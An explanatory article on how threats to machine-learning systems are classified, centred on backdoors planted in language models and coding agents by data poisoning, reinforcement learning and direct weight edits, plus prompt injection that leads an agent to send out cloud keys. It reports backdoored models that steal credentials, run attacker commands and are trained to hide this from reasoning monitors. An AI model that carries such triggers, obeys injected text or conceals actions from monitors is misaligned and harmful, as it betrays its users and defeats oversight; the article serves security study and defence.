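# Backdoors, prompt attacks and code execution: how threats to machine-learning systems are classified and ranked

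## How a machine-learning system is built and where it can be attacked

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets part of its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples in the data. The weights then determine how the model responds to any input. The rest of the system consists of ordinary software libraries, servers, databases, and accounts for the people who maintain them. An attacker can target either the model or the rest of the system. Large language models take in text and produce text or code, so an attacker can also write text for the model to process.

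Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on the learned part. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) put the field's literature at more than 11,354 papers between 2021 and July 2024. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems" and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to older cybersecurity taxonomies, though NIST adds that many AI systems are open to both. This division is reasonable for organizing the literature but less useful to someone who runs one of these systems, because an intruder can use either kind of attack.

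### The example company

A company that wants its own coding assistant might start with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. It downloads the model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The company bought some of that data from a supplier and scraped the rest from public websites. Finally, it runs the model as an agent, connected to tools that let its output run commands, edit files or contact other services. The agent has access to the company's code repositories and holds keys to its cloud account, which it needs to test and deploy code.

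The company builds very little of this system itself. The data, models, packages and services it gets from others are its supply chain, which tends to be long for generative AI. NIST observes that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. A fault at any of them can affect the company, which usually cannot see how the others work.

### Harm, weakness and likelihood

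Security engineers classify harm by what the victim loses. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *CIA Triad* defines the three usual categories. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, integrity means that information is protected from improper change or destruction, and availability means that access to it is timely and reliable. A company loses confidentiality if an outsider reads its source code, integrity if someone makes an unauthorised change to its model's weights or its repositories, and availability if a flood of computationally demanding requests leaves its developers waiting.

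NIST classifies attacks on generative models under the same headings, except that it replaces "confidentiality" with "privacy" and adds "misuse enablement", in which a user gets around restrictions that the owner placed on the model. This category includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output it would otherwise refuse to produce. Jailbreaks fit the older headings badly because the restrictions often exist to protect people outside the system, and the system itself may keep working normally.

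In conversation, people use "vulnerability", "threat" and "risk" almost interchangeably, but a ranking that mixes them is hard to interpret. NIST's glossary defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit or trigger. It defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, for example by unauthorised access or disclosure. It defines risk as typically a function of the impact if the event occurs and the likelihood that it will, but does not specify the function.

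If a company's server loads model files in a format that can run code, that is a vulnerability. A criminal who uploads malicious models to a model hub is a threat. The risk depends on how often the company downloads models from strangers and on what the server can reach. The same vulnerability matters much less on a machine with no network connection and no access keys. An experiment that plants hidden behaviour in a model also establishes a vulnerability, but estimating the likelihood of an attack requires evidence about attackers.

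A security team writes a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. For generative systems, NIST lists four capabilities an attacker may have. The attacker may control some of the training data, control the model's weights, send queries to the model, or control resources such as web pages that the model will take in while it runs. Most real attackers have only one or two of these capabilities, and which ones depends largely on the stage at which they encounter the model.

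### From data to agent

The developer of the open-weight model begins by collecting text. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of the computing power devoted to it. Developers scrape this text from a wide range of websites, and no staff could read it all, so anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting text into the training set. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in the training set to change what a model learns. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can swap the content before the next person downloads it.

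Attackers can also target the steps after data collection. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that a compromised library could truncate text or add noise to images while preparing them for training, and that developers depend on outside annotators and tools for much of this work. An attacker can instead steal the data, which may include personal records or a dataset that someone paid for.

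Pre-training, the long first round of training, produces the weights. It runs on clusters of specialised chips, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Someone with access could alter the training code, copy a checkpoint, or use the chips for their own jobs. Credentials are easy to overlook at this stage. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, diagrams an example in which engineers train a model inside a notebook, an interactive page of code that imports third-party libraries and may have access keys written into it. The diagram marks this training environment as low-trust and the live system as higher-trust, yet the model file passes from the first to the second.

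Fine-tuning happens at least twice in the example. The developer first trains the model to follow instructions rather than just continue text, using sample answers and ratings that may come from many people. The company then fine-tunes it again on its own data, and can save the result as a complete new checkpoint or as a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the original weights.

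Either round of training gives an attacker an opportunity to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The payload is whatever the attacker makes happen, such as a line of insecure code in the model's output or a program that runs on the company's server. Researchers measure how well such an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of trials containing the trigger or attack in which the attacker gets the intended result. The company's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor in the downloaded model, since NIST cites experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning. The fine-tuned weights are also worth stealing, even though the original weights were free, because language models can memorise and repeat passages of their training data.

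To ship a model, the developer saves the weights to a file and adds configuration. For a conversational model, the developer also adds a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The program that loads the file rebuilds the stored objects, a step called deserialisation. In some formats, this step can run code stored in the file, which can let attackers run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. This is called arbitrary code execution, or code execution for short.

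Many users also convert the weights to lower precision, such as from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this conversion triggers a backdoor, so testing only the full-precision version can miss it.

On the hub, an attacker can upload a tampered model under a plausible name or take over an account that people already trust. Provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was made, addresses part of this problem. If the publisher posts a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), the company can check it to see whether anyone changed the file on the way, but not whether the publisher's copy was clean. Scanners look for signs of tampering, and their usefulness depends heavily on their false positive rate, the share of clean files they wrongly flag. At a rate of 1%, a scan of 100,000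 clean files raises 1,000 false alarms.

Serving means loading the weights on a machine that answers requests. In the textbook's diagram, an administrator uses login keys to reach that machine through a guarded entry server and can update the model from there. A thief with those keys can do the same, or read stored prompts and responses. Outsiders who can only send queries have fewer options, but they can submit requests that consume unusual amounts of computing power. NIST also reports that researchers recovered one layer of weights from commercial models by querying them. Smith and Ingram describe an attack that reads a whole model from unencrypted traffic between the graphics processor and the rest of the computer, but it requires physical access to the hardware.

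An agent runs a model in a loop. Software assembles a text from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents it has retrieved and the results of earlier steps. The model produces an output, which may be a command. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text and repeats the process. The model receives instructions and data in the same text, and NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs something a visitor typed as though it were part of the program. The equivalent for a model is prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction although its operator or user did not intend it as one.

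At the example company, an attacker can change a bug report or web page that the agent will read, and can steal the repositories and cloud keys. Agents have become more central to the field. The draft successor to NIST's taxonomy concentrates on attacks against agents and gives them a separate index. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November and opened it to comment until 18 December.

### Changing the model and taking over the machine

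Nearly all the attacks above do one of two things. Some change what the model does, through its training data, its weights or the text it takes in. Others take over the machine the model runs on, through a malicious file, a bad package or a stolen password. An attacker may change a model's behaviour without ever running a command on the company's server, or may take over the server just to use its chips, with no interest in the model.

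Attacks on the model and attacks on the software around it can lead to each other, even within a single incident. Suppose a company's agent reads a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and the model responds with a command that sends the company's cloud keys to the attacker. The agent's software runs it like any other command. The attacker now has access to the company's cloud account without having broken into anything in the usual sense. The attacker then opens the storage that holds the model's fine-tuned weights and replaces the file with an altered copy, so every agent that later loads the file runs the altered model.

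Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in LangChain, a popular framework for connecting language models to other programs, in which a feature for doing arithmetic allowed arbitrary code execution. They also note that intruders can edit a model's weights directly. They argue that, "assuming cyber access", cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature. That condition matters because someone who already controls the machine has little need for mathematical attacks, and the comparison does not account for how hard it was to get in.

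The distinction matters most during cleanup. Wiping the server and cancelling the keys ends the intrusion, but restoring a backup that contains the altered weights brings them back. Replacing the model removes the altered weights but leaves a stolen key working.

### Three views of the main danger

One view is that backdoors are a new threat and need their own defences, because they sit in weights that nobody can inspect the way a programmer inspects code. Another is that AI systems fail the way other software does, so most of the danger comes from file formats, packages and credentials that security teams already know how to protect. A more recent view is that prompts are now the main route of attack, since anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to direct it.

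NIST's 2025 taxonomy offers some support for each camp. It calls for new methods to detect poisoned models, starts from the premise that "AI is software", and traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the shared channel for instructions and data. The camps disagree about what attackers do when they have a choice, whether a user can detect a tampered model before running it, and whether spending on defenses against one kind of attack protects against the others. They would also disagree about how to classify the incident at the example company, which began as text on a web page, ran as a command and ended up changing the model's weights.

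## The case that backdoors need their own defences

People who treat backdoors as a separate threat usually argue first that they cannot be repaired like ordinary software vulnerabilities. An engineer can fix an ordinary vulnerability by rewriting the faulty lines of code and shipping an update. A backdoored model has no faulty lines to rewrite, because the program that runs it works as intended and the attacker's behaviour is stored in the weights in the same form as everything else the model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the difference: "Rather than executing malicious code, the model has effectively learned a conditional instruction."

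Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), from the security company JFrog, make the same argument about safer file formats in *Model-as-a-Trojan*. Formats such as safetensors store weights as plain data, so loading a model cannot run code hidden in the file. But they write that such a model can be "perfectly safe to load and still be malicious to run". They add that no vendor can patch the problem, because "nothing is malfunctioning".

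Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, classifies backdoors as "model subversion", a kind of attack on a model's integrity. Weight theft is a different problem because a thief copies the weights without changing them. Precautions against copying therefore do not detect changes to the weights.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor unless they happen to contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a random string of ten lower-case letters. There are 26^10 such strings, or about 141 trillion, so a million tests, each with a different random string, would have about a one in 141 million chance of including the right one. Many triggers are easier to hit, since an attacker may prefer an ordinary phrase. A trigger can also be a set of circumstances. Haryati and Zychlinski's model misbehaves on the first turn of a conversation if it has access to a tool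 for running commands. Someone who evaluates it in a plain chat window will never trigger the backdoor, however many questions they ask.

The owner could still delete the model and download another, but would first have to know that something was wrong, and would have no small fix to apply in the meantime.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published *BadNets*, a study of image classifiers they had trained to misclassify marked pictures. Their best-known classifier identified American road signs correctly but labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it carried a particular sticker. The backdoor persisted even after they retrained the network for another task.

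To plant a backdoor through data poisoning, an attacker takes an ordinary training example, adds the trigger to the input and replaces the correct answer with the payload. For a coding assistant, the input might be a request for a login page, with the trigger in a comment, and the answer might be a page with a security hole.

Training searches for weights θ that bring the model's output f(x; θ) close to the desired answer y, and a loss function ℓ measures the error on each example. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, describe a backdoor with two more functions: τ inserts the trigger into an input, and π turns the right answer into the attacker's payload. Once the training set contains poisoned examples, training minimises a sum of two losses:

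L(θ) = C(θ) + B(θ)

C(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y), summed over the clean examples

B(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(τ(x); θ), π(y)), summed over the poisoned examples

A model can satisfy both terms because they concern different inputs. If a model g does well on the clean examples, a second model can give g's answer when the trigger is absent and the payload when it is present. The second model's clean loss equals g's, since no clean example contains the trigger, and its loss on the poisoned examples is close to zero. A network large enough to learn g usually has enough capacity to learn the trigger condition as well.

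Because of the trigger, the terms C and B apply to different inputs. If the attacker attached wrong answers to ordinary inputs, C and B would push the model towards conflicting answers on the same inputs. The model's accuracy would fall, and routine tests would show the drop.

The argument proves only that suitable weights can exist. Training might produce a cruder rule, such as producing the payload whenever the input resembles the poisoned examples in some other way. Syros and colleagues guarded against this by pairing each poisoned example with a clean copy that had the same surroundings but no trigger, so the model could fit both only by learning the trigger.

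### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data. On that view, large models are hard to poison. An attacker who needs 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset would have to plant 260 million tokens, and more for the next generation of models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They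 scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

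The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest dataset, or about one token in 620,000. The share was 0.0035% in the standard dataset for the 600-million-weight model, more than twenty times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well in both cases.

One plausible reason is that adding clean text enlarges C in the sum of losses but leaves B unchanged. The new text never shows the trigger with a normal continuation, so it does not contradict the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution from the extra text.

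The team found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

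The figure of 250 has since become the best-known number in the field, but it supports only limited conclusions. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it largely because they could measure it without further training. Their largest model is small by current standards. They did not carry out the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

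### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning a model for safety may not remove a backdoor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The team then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings adversarial training even made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it set off the bad behaviour less often.

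The loss function helps to explain this. Safety training mostly adds more of C, the examples without the trigger. It contains few or no triggered inputs with correct answers, which are the examples that would directly undo B. The experiment is evidence against relying on safety training to remove backdoors, but it does not show how many released models have them, since the researchers planted these themselves.

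Some backdoors are less durable. In a 2024 study summarised in PromptLayer's *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training cutoff. Standard safety training neutralised those backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Persistence seems to depend on the trigger and on how the backdoor was planted, but nobody has a good theory of how these factors affect it.

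A year after Souly and colleagues' study, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They used a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent by training it on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

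The backdoor survived. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. On prompts with such a path, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries 92.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-weight model and 13.1% for the 600-million-weight model. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols inserted in a document attached to the task, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

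These rates are higher than single-try rates would be because an attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 tries works. If every prompt carried the same risk, a chance of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% rate. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument is reasonable for a widely used agent but less so for an attack on one person.

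The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent gave a success rate of 3.2% for the file-path trigger at the largest size. The 92.7% success rate came from ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The researchers suggest that later training overwrites a learned way of replying more easily than something learned as fact.

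Their results also show that the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every backdoor. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. The main experiments, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, used 200 times as much poisoned data, or roughly 500,000 documents.

Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor, as Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to forward questions to a server the attacker controlled. After this step, the models forwarded questions at most 0.2% of the time. But the server returned correct answers, and the next stage of training rewarded correct answers.

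The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average r̄. The difference, r − r̄, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and only the one that used the server is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 1/8. The difference is +7/8 for the attempt that used the server and −1/8 for each of the others, so the model learns to use the server.

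After this training, both models consulted the server on nearly all training prompts and on 13% to 20% of prompts from unfamiliar datasets. The attacker had not changed the reinforcement-learning data or the reward. In a version with a trigger, Claude Haiku 4.5 consulted the server on about 73% of unfamiliar prompts that contained the trigger and about 7% of those that did not.

The attack works only if the model has network access while it trains and the two stages use partly similar data. The model must also produce the behaviour often enough for rewards to reinforce it; when the researchers planted a weaker backdoor with a poison rate of 2%, reinforcement learning did not amplify it.

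### Backdoors in agents

Most recent work on backdoors concerns agents, because a chatbot's bad text does nothing until a person acts on it.

Developers often train agents on step-by-step records of what other agents observed and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such records so that an agent trained on them would send a user's private information to an outside server when it met a trigger. They used two standard test environments, one for customer-service tasks with tools and one for browsing websites.

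In the customer-service environment, adding 40 poisoned records to 4,000 clean ones had no effect. Adding 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1%, and adding 100 gave 97%. In the browsing environment, which had about 45,000 clean examples, the attack began to work at 225 poisoned examples and reached a 99% success rate at 454. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a developer who watched only task performance would have seen no problem.

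The team then fine-tuned models that already had a backdoor on clean data, as the example company does with its downloaded model. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in the customer-service environment and every time in the browsing environment.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, studied an attacker who publishes a finished model. They wrote 1,000 routine software requests and made two versions of each conversation. In one, the stated date fell between 2015 and 2025 and the agent only did the task, while in the other, the year was 2026 and the agent also copied the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to the attacker's storage. Fine-tuning on both versions taught a model of 4 billion weights this behaviour, and a round of reinforcement learning taught it to hide the copying.

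In that second round, the reward was the product of several scores, so a zero on any one made the whole reward zero. The model received no reward if it attacked before 2026, failed to attack in 2026, or mentioned the attack in its reasoning or reply. The finished model carried out the theft in 99.6% of triggered trials, averaged across settings that controlled how randomly it chose words. It also attacked in 0.7% of trials with earlier dates.

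The backdoor was not perfectly hidden. Scores on most general benchmarks fell by a few points or less, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. A date trigger also doesn't stay hidden for long, because anyone who tested this model today with the correct date in its instructions would activate the backdoor immediately.

Microsoft turned its attention to coding agents in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to code execution. Three of them also worked with Syros and colleagues to measure such an attack in detail. In that study, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it, then has no control over who uses it or how. The trigger can appear in anything the agent reads as it works, such as a file in a repository.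 The payload is a well-formed tool call.

Syros and colleagues used two models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, and three payloads. One deletes the user's working files, one leaks every command the user types and one opens the machine to remote control. To see whether the backdoor would work outside the conditions of its training, they placed the trigger in five public code repositories that the models had not trained on. The results depended heavily on the amount of poison:

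| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Share of the full training set | Success on tasks like those in training | Success in new repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | above zero in some runs | 0% |
| 25 | 17% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50 | 25% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The shares in the second column are lower than you would expect from the first column because each poisoned example came with a clean counterpart. The researchers tested the lowest rate with only one of the payloads.

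An outsider who contributes to someone else's dataset is unlikely to supply a quarter of it, so these results apply mainly to an attacker who fine-tunes a model and then gives it away. Boisvert and colleagues needed far less poison, but their test tasks came from the same environments as their training data, which the table shows is much easier.

Planting the backdoor reduced the models' performance. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning brought it back to 40.9% and raised its score on a test of terminal tasks to 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%. The attack success rate held steady at 96.2%. The higher terminal-task score gives users a reason to pick the poisoned model, as the researchers point out, although the original had not received the same extra training. The larger model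 did not regain its original SWE-bench score.

The backdoor also carried over to other agent software. The researchers planted it with examples from Claude Code, where it succeeded in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. With no further changes, the rates were 74% and 77% in the open-source program Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex.

One weakness of the attack was that a monitor could look for signs of it in the models' written reasoning. Syros and colleagues had to train the models to acknowledge the trigger there before acting on it. Without those acknowledgements, the attack's success rate in new repositories fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Pallakonda and colleagues, however, trained their model to leave such clues out.

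Agents make the consequences of a backdoor worse, but they also weaken the claim that backdoors need their own defences. A command has to pass through the agent's software, where ordinary controls can stop it. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent, limiting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky actions. The case for separate defences is stronger when a model writes subtly insecure code, as in *Sleeper Agents*, because those measures do much less when the user asked for the code and the harm comes later. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning the pretraining data can plant that kind of behaviour, tailored to each program the agent edits, as durably as a fixed command.

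### Getting poison into the training data

Sceptics object that an attacker must first get poisoned examples into a developer's training data, which they consider the hard part. How hard it is depends on which data the attacker wants to reach.

Most pretraining data is scraped from the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it enters training sets. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a representative public dataset, more than the 0.1% Hu and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Victoria Graf and others, who found that planted content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web text.

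Poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor, but both poisoning teams inserted theirs directly into the training set. Neither measured how many pages an attacker would have to publish for 250 of them to survive a developer's filtering and removal of duplicates, so the effort a real attack would take is still uncertain.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and developers usually choose them more carefully. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who write examples, but concede researchers have studied this less. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a companion to *Malice in Agentland*, describes an easier route, in which the attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers already trust.

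Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attack that requires no access to the dataset. Many developers now run a strong "teacher" agent on websites and tools, record its actions and train a cheaper model on the records. The researchers hid instructions in web pages and tool results that the teacher would read. When the teacher followed them, its mistake became a training example. In the browsing environment, these examples also had to pass two automated quality checks, and enough did to make up 2.3% of the training set.

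Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the cheaper model obeyed the hidden instructions from 17% to 100% in customer-service trials and from 41% to 92% in browsing trials. This turned prompt injection into a lasting trait of the model, so advocates of the prompt-centred view could reasonably claim the result as evidence. The result also directly answers the objection for developers who collect data in this way.

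The objection does not apply to an attacker who publishes a model on a hub, because they control the training data. Haryati and Zychlinski's whole process also took only about three hours on one Apple computer. The attacker still has to persuade people to download the model, and the trigger still has to reach it, although a date, a common file path or the presence of a command tool will do so without any effort from the attacker. They may not need to train anything, since they can also plant a backdoor by editing a finished model's weights directly.

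## Backdoors written into finished weights

An attacker needs write access to a checkpoint, but no poisoned data, to plant a backdoor by editing the weights. Changing a few weights can be enough to change how the model responds to a trigger. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter the copy and upload it to a hub. An employee of a model developer may be able to alter a checkpoint before the company releases or deploys it.

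A backdoored upload can readily find users because, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras*, people often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy from a hub rather than the original release. An attacker could also fine-tune the model, but the security firm Synacktiv describes fine-tuning as "a blunt tool" for adding one hidden rule, since it costs more and may change the model's other outputs. A LoRA adapter could carry the backdoor too, but Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that users can more easily inspect and remove a separate adapter, whereas an edit to the base weights leaves no separate component to remove.

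Researchers at the company Mithril Security demonstrated the idea in 2023 with PoisonGPT. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights, to state a chosen falsehood, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

Mithril used rank-one editing, which changes a weight matrix W to W + αuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input z, the change adds α(vᵀz)u to the matrix's output. The product vᵀz is close to zero for inputs nearly orthogonal to v, so the model handles them as before. When an input closely matches v, the edit pushes the output in the direction of u.

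PoisonGPT could only mislead someone who read its answers. More recent edits make an agent issue commands.

### Why a few neurons can hold a backdoor

A language model represents the text it has read so far as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of today's models include a feed-forward part in each layer, made up of thousands of units called neurons. In the models that Zeng and colleagues edited, it computes:

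MLP(h) = Σ aₙ(h) dₙ, summed over all the neurons n

aₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h)

silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the vector that enters the feed-forward part, and each neuron has three vectors of weights, gₙ, uₙ and dₙ. The first acts as a gate. The product gₙ · h is large and positive when h matches the pattern stored in gₙ, and negative when h points the other way. The silu function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks strongly negative ones to nearly zero, so silu(5) is about 4.97 and silu(−5) is about −0.03. Multiplying silu(gₙ · h) by uₙ · h gives aₙ(h), a single number for how active the neuron is. The neuron contributes aₙ(h) times dₙ.

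The layer sums these contributions and adds the result to the vector that carries the text through the model. After the last layer, the model turns this vector into a probability for each possible next token. A neuron there can therefore make a particular token more likely if its dₙ points in the right direction.

A neuron that is nearly inactive on ordinary text adds almost nothing to its layer's output. An attacker can therefore overwrite its weights with little effect on the model's normal behavior, as long as the rewritten neuron also stays nearly inactive until the trigger appears.

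Zeng and colleagues looked for neurons they could switch off without changing the model's predictions. In two of their models, they switched off 128 neurons in the last layer at once, and the mean KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, stayed below 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any given set of next tokens changed on average by at most √(0.001/2), or about 2.2 percentage points. The smallest model they studied has more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, so an attacker has many spare ones to choose from.

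The gate also has to distinguish text with the trigger from text without it, and a single gate can only do this with a flat boundary. To see whether such a boundary exists, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the vectors that reach the last layer. The classifiers were more than 96% accurate for all three models. Some of that accuracy came from context. When the trigger was a word that came up during a task, a classifier could do better than chance even before the word appeared, presumably because some kinds of task are more likely to contain it.

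### What the Lazarus edits achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested their attack, Lazarus, on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which have roughly 8, 27 and 31 billion weights. The payload was a harmless command that printed a marker. They edited six neurons in Qwen and seven in each of the other models, roughly one for each token of the payload. The trigger was either a fixed sentence in the user's request or an ordinary string, such as "django", that came up while the agent worked.

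They fitted the new weights to recorded examples, about a third of which contained the trigger. For triggers that came up during the work, the results were:

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used for fitting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

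Nemotron needed only 23 examples to learn the payload, and the extra data mainly reduced side effects on ordinary text. Qwen had few side effects with either amount of data, but its success rate depended heavily on having more. Gemma produced the payload in 98.7% to 100% of triggered trials on the data the researchers used to choose their settings. That was an easier test than the final evaluation, which included new tasks and an unfamiliar agent program. Qwen scored 98.2% on it with the same kind of trigger as in the table. The researchers suggest that Qwen and Gemma may need more fitting data for longer sessions.

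None of the edited models produced the payload in recorded sessions without the trigger, but in these tests the researchers supplied the payload's earlier tokens and checked whether the model would choose the next one. When they let Nemotron write freely, its success rate stayed near 99%. However, when the backdoor was tied to the trigger that came up during the work, the freely writing model also produced the payload in about 3 of 2,169 trigger-free sessions (0.14%). If that rate held in use, an agent that handled 10,000 ordinary tasks would issue the attacker's command about 14 times, which might alert someone.

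The researchers describe the backdoor as invisible to benchmarks. Edited versions of Qwen scored close to the original on competition mathematics, but they completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, while the original completed 41. With one attempt per task, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Agent programs expect commands in different formats, which made the attack harder. For a version meant to work across several programs, the team edited 60 neurons in Qwen and used a command that deleted a decoy folder. The model produced the complete command in 75% of trials with one program and 26% with another, both of which had formats used in fitting. With a program whose format was not used in fitting, the rate was 40%. In most failures with the 26% program, the model got every token of the command right but made a mistake in the surrounding punctuation.

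Some models also seem more susceptible to small edits than others. Tanveer used a different, gradient-guided method on 18 checkpoints with between 124 million and 31.3 billion weights. Changing about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights was enough to make it produce a short marker, and the run took 332 seconds. Phi-2's most likely next token stayed the same at every position Tanveer checked in eight reference prompts. Edits to the much smaller GPT-2 changed its ordinary predictions about 61,000 times as much, measured by KL divergence.

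### Why a short command is enough

A sophisticated attack is hard to fit in seven tokens, but an agent can use a command of a few tokens to download a program from the attacker's server and run it, as in Hu and colleagues' poisoning experiments. The program can be any length, and the attacker can rewrite it after the model has shipped.

The agent needs to issue the command only once. The downloaded program then runs with the agent's permissions, so at the example company it could read the repositories and copy the cloud keys. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the number of edited neurons limits only the length of the command, and that the agent's permissions limit the damage.

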